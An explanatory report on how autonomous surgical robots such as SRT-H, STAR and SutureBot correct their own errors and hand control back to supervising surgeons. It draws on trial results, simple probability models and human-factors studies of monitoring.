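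SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders, for a total of 136 tasks, including 48 clips and 16 cuts. A trial this small provides little evidence about rarer failures. The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty, and nearly half consist of returning an instrument to its starting position.

Those returns may still have contributed to the result. Compounding error grows with the length of an uninterrupted task. The robot goes back to a standard position after every clip, which removes any drift its instrument has built up and starts the next task from a position that the demonstrations cover thoroughly. The *T* in the bound is then closer to the time needed to place one clip than to the length of the whole procedure. The return doesn't correct errors left in the tissue, such as a clip placed so high that there is no room for the next one.

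The robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science. That is roughly 48 corrections in the trial. The recovery demonstrations cover only the nine grasping, clipping and cutting tasks, so most of the corrections presumably happened during those tasks, about two for every three tasks.

Some of SRT-H's 48 corrections may have been needless, and the low-level policy might have fixed some of the errors by itself when it looked again, so the robot didn't necessarily escape failure 48 times. Its chance of success without the corrections depends heavily on what share of them mattered. If each correction had a 10% chance of preventing a failure, a run with six corrections would have succeeded without them with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each had a 50% chance, that probability drops to 0.5⁶, or under 2%. Either way, a robot that never made the errors would have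 been better than one that corrected them all, because each correction is another chance for something to go wrong.

People had also made the organs easier to operate on. Hansen and colleagues report that, in the training set, someone first dissected the tissue around the tubes until the critical view of safety was clear. A third robot arm held the organ almost upright, a rack supported it from below and the endoscope stayed still. A clamp on the end of the cystic duct kept bile from running out. The team left out about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The eight test organs were presumably prepared in much the same way, because the policy had learned from organs with two separable tubes.

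Unusual anatomy matters for self-correction because it can produce an error that looks like normal progress. If the artery has two branches, a robot that expects two tubes may clip the duct and one branch, then report that it has finished. Its applier was never in a bad position, so its training would not lead it to raise the flag. The people who selected the organs screened out such anatomy before the operations, so the trial did not test whether the robot could handle it.

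Bench tests leave out bleeding and breathing. Daniel Herron, a surgeon at Mount Sinai in New York who took no part in the study, pointed out in the article that Awesome Capital reproduced that a patient's heartbeat also shakes the tissue and smoke from cautery can cloud the view. He said that both the easiest and the hardest operations he ever did were gallbladder removals, and the study's eight prepared organs are unlikely to include a case as difficult as his hardest.

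*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) later described a learned policy that completed a different operation, removal of the appendix, in three of four live rabbits.

### Removing one part at a time

In an *ablation*, engineers remove a component and run the system again to find out what that component contributes. Kim and colleagues compared SRT-H with four reduced versions, measuring success, time and the ability to recover.

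| Version | What the team removed | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | The corrective instructions | Whether the robot needs explicit corrections |
| No high-level DAgger | The later training on language corrections | Whether staged mistakes are enough |
| End-to-end | The division into two policies | Whether a single network does as well |
| No wrist cameras | The cameras on the instruments | Whether the endoscope is enough |

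The task-only version is the most relevant to self-correction. Its low-level policy can still adjust in response to new images, but it receives no instruction to stop clipping and back away. Comparing its success rate with the full system's would show how many of the 48 corrections mattered. Kim and colleagues say in their abstract that the hierarchical approach improved the policy's ability to recover, but they do not say by how much. That approach also includes the division into two policies, so their statement does not isolate the effect of the corrective instructions.

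Zbinden and colleagues report that the version without wrist cameras placed the first clip in three of three attempts, placed the third clip in two of three, and cut the cystic duct in two of three, succeeding in seven of nine attempts overall. The full system completed these three tasks on all eight test organs, succeeding in 24 of 24 attempts. If the cameras made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance that both failures occurred among the nine attempts without them. The results therefore suggest that the cameras help, but they are not conclusive.

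*Surgical Robot Transformer* found that wrist cameras improved performance considerably, especially where the robot had to judge depth precisely. A clip applier that has stopped short of a tube can look much like one that has gone past it when seen from the front, but the two need opposite corrections. A wrist camera shows the difference because it views the instrument from another angle.

The high-level policy, however, receives only the endoscope's images. If an error is visible only from the wrist cameras, the high-level policy is unlikely to flag it, and the low-level policy has to handle it under its existing instruction. ZME Science points out that the wrist cameras are also too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery. Unless someone makes them smaller, the version closest to what a patient could have today is the one without them, which failed two of its nine attempts.

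Zbinden and colleagues used those nine attempts to check their simulator, Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, a world model that predicts video. They started it from the first image of each real attempt, let the policy operate inside the generated video, and had people judge the outcome. The policy succeeded in eight of the nine simulated attempts and seven of the nine real ones. In some of the generated videos, the scissors missed the duct or grabbed and cut the wrong tube. A simulated wrong cut is weak evidence about the real robot because the simulator sometimes invents impossible events, but a wrong cut is the error that matters most, and there is no harm in looking for it in simulation.

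The work on the simulator also exposes a gap in the gallbladder data, which contains successes and recoveries but no complete failures. In a separate set of suturing tasks, Zbinden and colleagues trained the simulator once with failed attempts and once without. It overstated the real success rates by an average of 14 percentage points when trained with failures and 32.5 when trained without them. In its videos, a needle might snap into a gripper that had missed it. A network trained only on mistakes that were corrected may come to predict recovery even when an attempt would fail. If the same applies to a policy, recovery demonstrations would teach it how to recover better than they teach it to recognize when it can't.

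### The surgeon's times and the people around the robot

In a preliminary comparison, an expert surgeon and SRT-H did the same tasks on the same organs. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but was nearly 41% slower, so it would need about 85 seconds for a sequence that takes the surgeon one minute.

The team had modified the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue. This removed differences in anatomy from the comparison, but without real clips or cuts, the comparison could not test whether the robot or the surgeon closed clips more securely. Smooth movement doesn't prove good judgement either, since a robot can move smoothly to the wrong tube. Because only one surgeon took part, the difference in speed may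 reflect that person as much as surgeons in general.

The extra time is unlikely to matter much. A few more minutes under anaesthetic would be worthwhile if the robot injured the bile duct less often than surgeons do, but the trial was far too small, and too unlike surgery on a living patient, to show whether it would.

SRT-H still needed people during the operations. Every few tasks, it paused for someone to load a clip or to swap the clip applier for scissors or back again, which is usually a nurse's job. Each gallbladder needs six clips and, because the robot clips and cuts one tube before starting on the other, three instrument changes. Over eight gallbladders, that makes 48 clips and 24 changes. None of this help involved steering, so it is consistent with the claim that the robot operated without human intervention.

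That person could also have noticed a misplaced clip before the robot started cutting. There is no indication that anyone stepped in during the trial. In a hospital, the pause after the third clip would be a good time for a surgeon to inspect the tubes and approve the cut. This would add little delay, because the robot has to wait for its scissors anyway.

Descriptions of the work differ on whether the robot performed a whole operation. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told the *Guardian* that it was "really a full procedure", as quoted by ZME Science, while Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) introduces an interview with him by describing "a portion of a gallbladder surgery". The second description is more accurate, because a person had exposed the tubes before the robot began, and the gallbladder still had to be separated from the liver after the robot's last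 cut. Surgeons work out which tube is which during the dissection that exposes them, and SRT-H made all its corrections after a person had done that part.

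## Learned recovery in suturing and other tasks

After a near miss with the clip applier, SRT-H could usually back away and try again on the same intact tube. Suturing allows fewer retries, because a failed attempt often changes the grip on the needle, the path of the thread or the tissue.

The gripper holds a curved suture needle by its thin shaft, so the needle can slip or turn in the jaws when the tip meets resistance. The gripper's position then no longer shows where the tip is, and the cameras cannot show it either once it is inside the tissue. To fix a bad grip, the robot has to put the needle down or pass it to the other gripper, and it may drop the needle. The thread trails behind and can loop around an instrument, so reversing the motion may tighten a tangle. The robot can withdraw the needle from a bad puncture, but the hole stays. If the second attempt goes in a millimetre away,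 the thread may tear through the thin strip of tissue between the two holes. STITCH could not retry bad insertions, and they ended more of its unaided trials than any other cause.

### SutureBot

*SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of learned suturing on a da Vinci Research Kit, created by a team that included several of the researchers behind SRT-H. The robot places one stitch in a soft practice pad. It picks up the needle with the left gripper, passes it to the right, drives it through both walls of the wound, grasps it again on the far side, pulls it free and ties a knot.

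SutureBot's training set contains 1,890 demonstrations, and 454 of them (24%) are recoveries. To collect the recoveries, Haworth and colleagues ran an early policy to find its common failures, then recorded people starting from those failure states and completing the task. SRT-H's demonstrators had to guess how the robot would go wrong. Like SRT-H, SutureBot has a high-level and a low-level policy, but Haworth and colleagues describe no separate corrective instruction, so if the needle slips, the low-level policy has to deal with it under the same instruction.

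They compared four low-level policies. ACT is a fairly small network that they trained from scratch. The other three, π₀, GR00T N1 and OpenVLA-OFT, are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that their developers had pretrained on general images, text and robot data. Each policy attempted ten stitches.

| Policy | Pickup | Needle through both walls | Pull-through | Knot | Whole stitch | Average error at entry / exit |
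|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 / 2.6 mm |
| π₀ | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 / 3.2 mm |
| GR00T N1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 / 2.9 mm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none / 2.8 mm |

A policy can retry a stage as many times as the time limit allows, which is 60 seconds for the pull-through and 120 seconds for each of the other stages. Haworth and colleagues do not count the retries, so it is unclear how many of ACT's nine pickups succeeded on the first attempt. After a failed stage, a person reset the system before the next one, which is how π₀ could tie four knots without completing a single stitch.

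ACT completed three of ten stitches, close to the rate of about 26% given by multiplying the success rates of its stages (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9). The pull-through was the weakest stage, as it often was for STITCH. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, and ACT completed the pull-through seven times in another ten trials with what looks like the same configuration.

The team marked the target points with ultraviolet ink, which was invisible while the robot worked, and afterwards measured how far the stitch was from the marks. STAR's stitches were 3 mm apart, so errors like ACT's would take up much of that gap. The exit point was less accurate than the entry point, partly because the angle of entry limits where the needle can come out. The policies also have no memory of earlier images, which leaves them uncertain about a needle hidden in the tissue.

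A person chose the target points on the camera image. In a separate comparison, drawing these points on the policy's input image reduced ACT's average entry error from 3.2 to 1.3 mm and π₀'s from 3.9 to 1.0 mm. Policies trained this way slowed down near the target and lined the needle up more carefully. This is a good time for a correction because the needle has not yet made a hole. The scoring does not account for this care, since a throw apparently counts as a success even if the needle made one false puncture first. Haworth and colleagues leave measures of tissue damage to future work.

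None of the experiments removed the recovery demonstrations, so their contribution is unknown. Training on gallbladder surgery also did not appear to help with suturing. The team trained one version of π₀ on about 20,000 recordings from the SRT-H project, mostly of gallbladder surgery, before training it on suturing. That version passed 13 of 40 stages, while ordinary π₀ passed 21.

ACT also did worse when conditions changed. It passed 30 of 40 stages in the familiar setting, but only 18 on wounds of other shapes, 19 under different lighting and 13 with the two instruments swapped. It completed no stitch in any of these tests, so any ability to rescue a stitch that it learned from the recovery demonstrations was not enough to make up for even a change in lighting.

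### Following the surgeon's thread

A robot could also take a smaller part in suturing. In open surgery, an assistant usually catches the loose thread after each stitch and holds it taut while the surgeon places the next. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained four policies to do this with an inexpensive robot arm and two webcams, using 160 demonstrations on a silicone phantom. Missing the thread does little harm, so retrying should be much safer in this task than in driving a needle.

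Each policy made 20 attempts to grasp a thread that a person held still. π₀ succeeded in 75%, a diffusion policy and a small vision-language-action model called SmolVLA in 65% each, and ACT in 50%. Most failures were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. More demonstrations did not fix these errors. With only the camera on the arm, they rose to 40–65% of attempts, which is consistent with the finding from SRT-H that a second viewing angle helps.

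The diffusion policy often stopped to adjust its aim and took an average of 28 seconds per attempt. π₀ moved smoothly, took under seven seconds and succeeded more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the hesitation to the way a diffusion policy computes its movements, so a robot that keeps adjusting is not necessarily correcting an error. When the experimenters removed the blue surgical drape around the phantom, 90% of the diffusion policy's attempts broke down altogether, which they defined as the arm never setting off, wandering away or repeating a movement without making progress.

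A surgeon then sewed five wounds of five stitches each with π₀ as the assistant. The robot followed the thread correctly for 23 of the 25 stitches (92%), and for all five in three of the wounds. Chance may explain part of the rise from 75%, but the surgeon was also now allowed to nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one might for a human assistant. Nobody counted these nudges, so the surgeon may have done much of the correcting in this trial. In the two failures, the gripper was so far off that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct the robot.

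### Unfamiliar tissue and more frequent replanning

Real tissue varies more from one trial to the next than SutureBot's practice pad or the silicone phantom. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They trained policies to pick up a needle and to cut a clipped tube on a gallbladder, using either phantom demonstrations alone or phantom demonstrations plus surgical videos. The videos don't record the instruments' movements, so a program estimated them from the images.

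When ACT learned to cut from phantom demonstrations alone, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on the phantom and 3 of 20 on real gallbladders outside the body. Adding the videos raised these numbers to 17 and 14. The team also tested gallbladders whose duct and artery had swapped sides or still had tissue around them, and adding the videos raised successes there from 3 to 10 of 20. SRT-H's developers had kept organs with abnormal anatomy out of its data. SurgVIL is a different system, but its failure in half of these trials suggests that such anatomy could cause serious trouble for SRT-H.

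An experimenter stopped any trial that took longer than 40 seconds or looked likely to damage tissue, and scored it as a failure. Chen and colleagues don't report separate counts for these two kinds of failure, or the number of retries. They do say that the policies trained only on phantoms often misjudged depth or went for the wrong tube, and that both errors happened less often after training with videos.

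Training on more phantom demonstrations did not improve performance on tissue. Increasing the needle demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 raised ACT's score on the practice pad from 17 to 19 of 20, but its score on pig liver and gallbladder fell from 1 to 0. Recovery demonstrations recorded on a phantom may also fail to help on tissue, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

*Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the University of Central Florida, uses a single network to predict both the coming camera images and the movements that should lead to them. In simulated tests on four tasks, it carried out four of every 16 planned movements, then looked again and replanned. Training the network on surgical video before training it on demonstrations raised average success from 63.5% to 77.8%. The success rate was 99% for picking up a needle but only 62% for passing it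 between the grippers, which a suturing robot has to do repeatedly.

Replanning more often did not consistently raise the success rate. In the version trained on video, the rate was 86% when the robot replanned after every movement, 70% after every two, 86% after every four and 80% after every eight. Replanning gives the robot a chance to respond to an error, but it presumably helps only if the policy has learned how to respond to what has changed. Bao and colleagues do not count retries or recoveries, so it is unclear from the success rates how often the robot recovered from a failing attempt.

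Results from a simulator may also change on a real robot. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) found seven studies that had tested systems in both settings. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in the simulator to 50 points lower.

### Training the retry itself

The surgical systems above mostly learned recovery as a by-product of learning the task, or from a minority of the demonstrations. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained recovery as a skill in its own right. Their two-armed robot does household jobs such as putting a shirt on a hanger, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box.

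In RaC, the robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then attempts the task while a person watches and takes over when a failure looks imminent. The person has to follow two rules:

1. Move the robot back to a familiar position from earlier in the task, then complete the current step from there.
2. End the run as soon as that step is complete.

Hu and colleagues call the two halves of the first rule "recovery" and "correction". Their "correction" means completing the interrupted step, a narrower meaning than the one used elsewhere in this report. Without this rule, operators mostly continued from wherever the robot had got stuck. The second rule keeps the training data free of later steps that start from positions the robot would not have reached by itself. The team then retrains the policy and repeats the process.

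The method works because backing away is usually easier than completing the task. A robot can hold a hanger above a shirt in many acceptable positions, but it has to insert the hanger into the collar in almost exactly one way. Once the robot can reliably return to a good starting position, it can keep trying.

After training on five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system from another laboratory had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours, but the robots and setups differed, so the comparison is rough. In a direct comparison on their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations. Success also rose with the average number of recoveries per successful run. This does not prove the recoveries caused the improvement, because the later policies had also trained on more data.

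### What would change with living tissue

A shirt that slips off a hanger is still a perfectly good shirt. Tissue may not be as good after a failed attempt, and a small extension of the retry argument shows how much this matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. After a failed attempt, the robot gets back to a good starting position with probability *c*, but the attempt has caused lasting harm with probability *h*, in which case the whole task counts as a failure. If the robot can retry as often as it likes, its overall chance of success *S* satisfies

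*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*cS*,

which gives

*S* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*c*).

In an invented example, *p* is 60% and *c* is 90%. If failed attempts do no harm, as with the shirt, retries raise the success rate from 60% to 94%. The rate is 89% if one failed attempt in ten does lasting harm, and 73% if half do. The formula also assumes that the fifth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic for tissue that has begun to swell or bleed.

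The familiar position that RaC depends on may also no longer exist. The robot can return its gripper to the right place above a wound, but the wound now has an extra needle hole, and blood may block the view. If the needle is halfway through the tissue, the robot has to draw it back along its own curve, because a straight pull could tear the tissue. Once the thread is tight, returning to the start means cutting the stitch out. A surgical version of RaC would probably need a rule for when to stop retrying, as well as demonstrations of how to withdraw safely.

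Collecting the data would be harder too. Like DAgger, RaC needs a partly trained policy to make real mistakes, and the policy could do that on organs outside the body but not on patients. RaC also ends the run after each intervention, which can't be done in an operation because somebody has to finish it.

Researchers have begun testing learned policies on live animals. In the appendix removals mentioned earlier, which involved circulation and breathing, a learned policy completed the operation in three of four rabbits. That count does not show how many errors the robot made during the operations or who corrected them. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies, in a search that ran to March 2026, and found no report of a robot operating autonomously on a living person with a policy trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. That finding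 does not cover imitation learning, which most of the systems here use.

The table compares the main systems. "Not counted" means the researchers did not report the number of corrections, and a dash means the table has no figure. The success rates come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the robots.

| System and task | Test setting | Success | Corrections by the robot | Human intervention |
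|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, joining bowel | Living pigs | 66.3% of 86 stitches right at the first attempt | None for missed stitches | 29 position adjustments, plus approval of plans and needle firing |
| STITCH 2.0, closing a wound | Phantom | 74.4% of planned stitches unaided | – | None in this test; 100% of stitches with up to two interventions per wound |
| SRT-H, clipping and cutting | Pig gallbladders, ex vivo | 8 of 8 | About 48 | Loading clips and changing instruments |
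| SutureBot with ACT, one complete stitch | Practice pad | 3 of 10 | Not counted | Choosing target points; a reset after each failed stage |
| Wang and colleagues, π₀ grasping a thread | Phantom | 15 of 20 | Not counted | None during the attempt |
| Wang and colleagues, π₀ assisting a surgeon | Phantom | 23 of 25 stitches | Not counted | Uncounted nudges of the thread; manual correction in both failures |
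| SurgVIL with ACT, cutting a tube | Gallbladders, ex vivo | 14 of 20 with normal anatomy, 10 of 20 with abnormal | Not counted | Stopping slow or dangerous trials |
| Surgical WAM, four tasks | Simulator | 77.8% on average | Not counted | None |
| Learned policy, appendix removal | Living rabbits | 3 of 4 | – | – |
| RaC, hanging a shirt | Household task | 78.3% of 60 trials | Counted; more in later training rounds | Takeovers during training |

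## Handing control back to the surgeon

When a robot cannot recover from an error, the surgeon has to finish the step. The robot first has to stop the faulty movement and leave its instruments in a state the surgeon can work from. It also has to alert the surgeon, preferably with a reason, and release the controls. Any of these actions can fail independently. For example, SRT-H routinely pauses to have clips loaded, so if it froze without an alert, the surgeon might mistake the failure for an ordinary pause.

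Thompson and colleagues distinguish two ways of starting a handover. In one, the supervisor decides when to step in, which requires watching the robot continuously and predicting what it will do next. SRT-H worked this way. Axel Krieger told Science Friday that the surgeon could always stop the robot and take over, and that his team ran it "quite slow" so that people could intervene. Some of its 41% lag behind the surgeon was therefore deliberate. If a person needs two seconds to react, an instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels 20 mm in that time, and at half the speed it travels 10 mm.

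The robot can also ask the surgeon for help. According to Empleo and colleagues, most earlier systems switched control between robot and surgeon based only on the stage of the task. They propose that the robot's uncertainty should also trigger the switch, and suggest training the robot further on the surgeon's corrective movements, much as SRT-H's developers used spoken corrections.

### Why stopping is not always safe

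A hip-milling robot can stop at almost any point because the bone stays as the burr left it, but soft tissue keeps moving after the robot stops.

In a hypothetical example, a grasper is pulling on a blood vessel with a force of 1.5 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple, when the robot freezes. Each millimetre of stretch adds 0.2 newtons. The patient's next breath moves the tissue 5 mm away from the grasper, which raises the pull to 2.5 newtons even though the grasper has not moved. To stop safely here, the robot would have to keep moving the grasper with the patient's breathing so that the pull stays at 1.5 newtons.

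Letting go of tissue can be worse than holding on. If the grasper releases the neck of the gallbladder, the organ may fall back across the two tubes and hide them from the surgeon who has just been called. If the jaws are holding a torn vessel shut, opening them restarts the bleeding.

A bleed that has already begun continues whatever the robot does. At 60 ml per minute, a rate invented for illustration, the patient loses 10 ml of blood during a ten-second handover. That loss is harmless in itself, but in keyhole surgery it may be enough to cover the spot the surgeon has to find. The robot should probably sound the alarm before doing anything else, while holding its camera still and maintaining any pressure it is already applying to the vessel.

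The right way to stop depends on what the instruments are doing, but a robot often stops because its information about the scene has become unreliable. The program could instead choose the fallback beforehand. Before the robot pulled on a vessel, the program would store a movement that eases the tension, and the robot would not start pulling unless such a movement existed.

*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* calls for real-time fail-safe mechanisms and says that breathing and the closeness of the great vessels will probably delay autonomous surgery in the chest. Research on such safeguards is sparse. Shahid and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the applied studies in their review reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation.

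### A robot that asks before it stitches

A robot that asks for help before it acts avoids most of these problems, because nothing is under tension yet. In 2021, the team behind STAR, the bowel-suturing robot, tried this on synthetic tissue. STAR sewed shut the vaginal cuff, the top of the vagina, which a surgeon has to close after removing the uterus. Before each stitch, the robot predicted whether it could place the stitch unaided. If its confidence was high, it went ahead. Otherwise, it asked the operator to consider adjusting the tool's position.

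The idea grew out of work on shared control. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* that full automation was not yet feasible in complex surgery. UM Ventures, the University of Maryland's technology-transfer office, describes a related invention that bases its confidence measures on signals recorded while the robot and a person do the task separately.

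In the 2021 tests, STAR predicted with 94.74% accuracy whether a stitch would succeed without help. At the threshold used, the operator adjusted 13 of the 52 planned stitches (25%). With this help, STAR placed 98.1% of the stitches correctly, compared with 85.4% when it worked alone.

These figures allow a rough check on how often the robot was right to ask for help. The 98.1% success rate fits 51 of 52 stitches, so at most one of the 39 unadjusted stitches failed, and the robot was right to go ahead at least 97% of the time. The requests for help are harder to judge, but if 85.4% of the same 52 stitches would have succeeded unaided, about eight would have failed. Since one failed anyway, the operator would have prevented about seven failures, and nearly half of the 13 adjustments would have been unnecessary.

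A later paper from the group, *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023), suggests a better result. It calls the same 25% a rate of failed placement in one passage and a rate of manual adjustment in another. If all 13 stitches would have failed, every request was justified. The 94.74% accuracy fits this reading better, since it implies only about three wrong predictions in 52. The share of justified requests is therefore somewhere between half and nearly all, and how much a surgeon would trust the next request depends heavily on where in that range it falls.

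The 2023 system tries to remove the reason for asking. Its planner scores each possible position of the suturing tool using a three-dimensional image of the tissue, made up of many points. It imagines the tip of the tool at that position and sorts the nearby tissue points into those that would lie inside the jaw and those that would collide with either side of the tool. While the cuff is still open, the score is

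*J* = *W*(in the jaw) − *W*(one side) − *W*(other side),

where each *W* adds up the weights of the points in that group. Points close to the tip count for more, and a colliding point counts for more the further it lies beyond the edge of the jaw. Suppose that the tool's first position gives 40 in the jaw and 25 on one side, for a score of 15. Turning the tool slightly gives 45 and 5, for a score of 40, so the planner chooses the second position.

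In a test where the needle was not fired, the new planner got the edge of the tissue into the jaw at 35 of 36 planned points, compared with 66% for the 2021 planner, which chose a position but not an angle. In four complete closures of the synthetic cuff, 97.7% of the stitches needed no repositioning. The one exception was at a fold in the tissue, where the needle could not have passed through correctly. Kam and colleagues use *J* only to choose a position, but it would also be sensible to call the surgeon if even the best position scores low.

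Despite the 97.7% figure, a person still had to approve every approach, every firing of the needle and every tightening of the thread. The software also paused if one of its components reported an error, and it limited the pull on the thread to 2 newtons to avoid tearing the tissue.

### Where to set the alarm

Any robot that asks for help needs a threshold for when to ask, and a lower threshold catches more failures but causes more interruptions. FoMo-FD sets a tolerable rate of false alarms first and accepts the resulting detection rate. The threshold can also be chosen by weighing the harm from missed failures against the disruption from interruptions.

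The table gives the average results for a hypothetical operation of 100 actions, five of which will fail unless someone intervenes. It compares three alarm settings with detection rates of 60%, 80% and 96% and false alarm rates of 2%, 8% and 30%, respectively.

| Alarm threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Total interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
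| Medium | 4.0 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Low | 4.8 | 0.2 | 28.5 | 33.3 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches one more failure for about seven more interruptions. Lowering it from medium to low adds about 27 interruptions for each further failure caught. If an interruption takes 30 seconds, those 27 take up nearly 14 minutes of operating time. That delay would be far too long for a missed grasp that the robot could simply repeat, but easily justified if it caught a severed bile duct.

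This suggests setting the threshold separately for each action. Let *p* be the chance that the action will fail, *M* the harm if it does, *I* the cost of an interruption, and *q* the chance that the surgeon, once called, prevents the failure. Calling the surgeon reduces the expected harm by *pqM*, so the robot should call if

*p* > *I*/(*qM*).

Suppose that *q* is 90%. If a wrong cut is a thousand times as bad as an interruption, the robot should call the surgeon whenever the chance of a wrong cut exceeds about 0.1%. If a failed grasp is three times as bad as an interruption, the robot should call only when the chance of a failed grasp exceeds 37%. A robot that can't estimate the chance of a wrong cut to within a tenth of a percent should ask the surgeon before every cut.

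The value of *q* depends on how soon the alarm comes, how quickly the surgeon can understand the situation, and probably how many earlier alarms were false, but the formula treats it as a fixed property of the surgeon. If a robot interrupts 33 times for fewer than five real problems, the surgeon may start dismissing alarms, and the low threshold would then prevent fewer failures than the table shows.

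### How quickly people take over

Kam and colleagues report how often the operator adjusted the tool, but not how long each adjustment took. Driving researchers have timed handovers more systematically. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people travelled along a motorway at 70 miles per hour in an automated car that occasionally asked them to take back control. The median time to do so was about four and a half seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and about six seconds for drivers who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

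The wide range of response times is probably the finding that matters most for surgery. If a robot can hold a vessel safely for six seconds, the average supervisor will take over in time but some will not, so the robot has to be able to hold it for as long as the slowest supervisor needs.

The times themselves apply less well to surgery. The drivers had no reason to hurry, and a surgeon who can see blood would presumably react faster. A robot can also often hold still, unlike a car at 70 miles per hour. But a driver can take in an ordinary road at a glance, while a surgeon may have to work out which tube the robot has clipped and where its needle is. If the console controls no longer line up with the instruments, the surgeon also has to realign them before moving anything.

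Adding FoMo-FD's one-second alarm delay to the median takeover time in driving studies gives five or six seconds before a person is in control. For a movement as quick as STAR's needle stroke, the supervisor can make a useful decision only before it starts.

Taking the controls quickly is little help if the surgeon misunderstands why the robot stopped. *Real-time digital assistance improves surgeon efficiency and autonomy in robotic microvascular anastomosis*, a small pilot study from 2026, measured this understanding with Symani, a robot that surgeons steer by hand to sew very small blood vessels. When Symani exited remote control, the surgeons' explanation matched the reason in the system's log only 26% of the time. With Synaptix, a digital assistant, it matched 75% of the time.

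Those surgeons had been steering the robot themselves until the moment it stopped, so a supervisor who was only watching would probably do no better. Synaptix also reduced the share of cases in which a human assistant had to reposition instruments, manage the exit or troubleshoot. For vessels 1 mm wide, that share fell from 23.7% to zero. This suggests that an alarm should come with a reason, although the study did not test autonomy. SRT-H's corrective instructions could supply part of that reason, since "move the applier back" at least shows which instrument has the problem.

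### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A supervisor also has to notice failures that trigger no alarm. An aviation psychology experiment published by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993 shows how badly people can do this. Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures, apparently because they were lulled into no longer checking. When its reliability varied from one period to the next, they caught about four-fifths.

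In a further experiment, the participants' only job was to watch the engine gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures. This is encouraging for a surgeon who only watches one robot for a few minutes, but less so for one who also dictates notes or supervises two operating rooms. The automatic system in the experiment also failed much more often than would be acceptable in a surgical robot, so the participants had more reminders to stay alert.

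Interventions are already becoming rare in bench tests. Physics Today's *Surgical robot performs first autonomous procedure* (2016) reports that an early STAR worked fully autonomously about 60% of the time in four live piglets. *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis* (2024) reports that µSTAR, a smaller relative that sews blood vessels, needed intervention for one in ten stitches in tissue outside the body. The 2023 cuff closures needed it for about one in 44.

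OR Manager's *Autonomous surgical robot makes strides in soft-tissue precision* (2025) reports that STAR placed nearly six stitches before it needed human correction. That figure matches STAR's tests on phantom bowel, but in living pigs the robot averaged only about three.

Krieger represents the view that supervision makes an imperfect robot acceptable. He told Science Friday that the plan is "always surgeon supervision". He expects each surgeon's caseload to double within ten years, and wants the robot to take over portions of an operation, for example late in the day when the surgeon is tired, while the surgeon watches and intervenes if necessary. Bench results support part of this view. People raised STAR's success on the synthetic cuff from 85.4% to 98.1%, and in Thompson and colleagues' trials on chicken and beef they rescued most of the attempts the robot would have failed. A surgeon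 can also deal with errors that no designer foresaw, which no monitor can be relied on to do.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, is the best-known statement of the opposite view. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, so the operator loses practice at the routine work and then has to take over at the most difficult moment, after a long period of watching nothing happen. If robots clipped all the easy gallbladders, a young surgeon's first unaided clipping might be on a bleeding one. A robot would also help Krieger's tired surgeon less than it seems, because the surgeon would still have to monitor the operation, and tiredness impairs vigilance too.

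These positions differ mainly over how the supervisor's rescue rate changes as the robot improves. If the robot fails in a share *e* of operations and the supervisor rescues a share *q* of those, the combined failure rate is *e*(1 − *q*). Suppose that a robot fails in 10% of operations and an alert supervisor rescues 95% of the failures. The combined rate is 0.5%. A better robot fails in only 1%, but its supervisor has grown used to success and rescues only 40% of the failures. The combined rate is then 0.6%, so the patient is slightly worse off even though the robot fails a tenth as often. These numbers are invented, and a fall from 95% to 40% may be too pessimistic for a surgeon with no other task. But the trials on synthetic cuffs, chicken and beef cannot rule it out, because their operators dealt with frequent failures, and a high rescue rate under those conditions is weak evidence of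 how well a surgeon would respond after a hundred uneventful operations.

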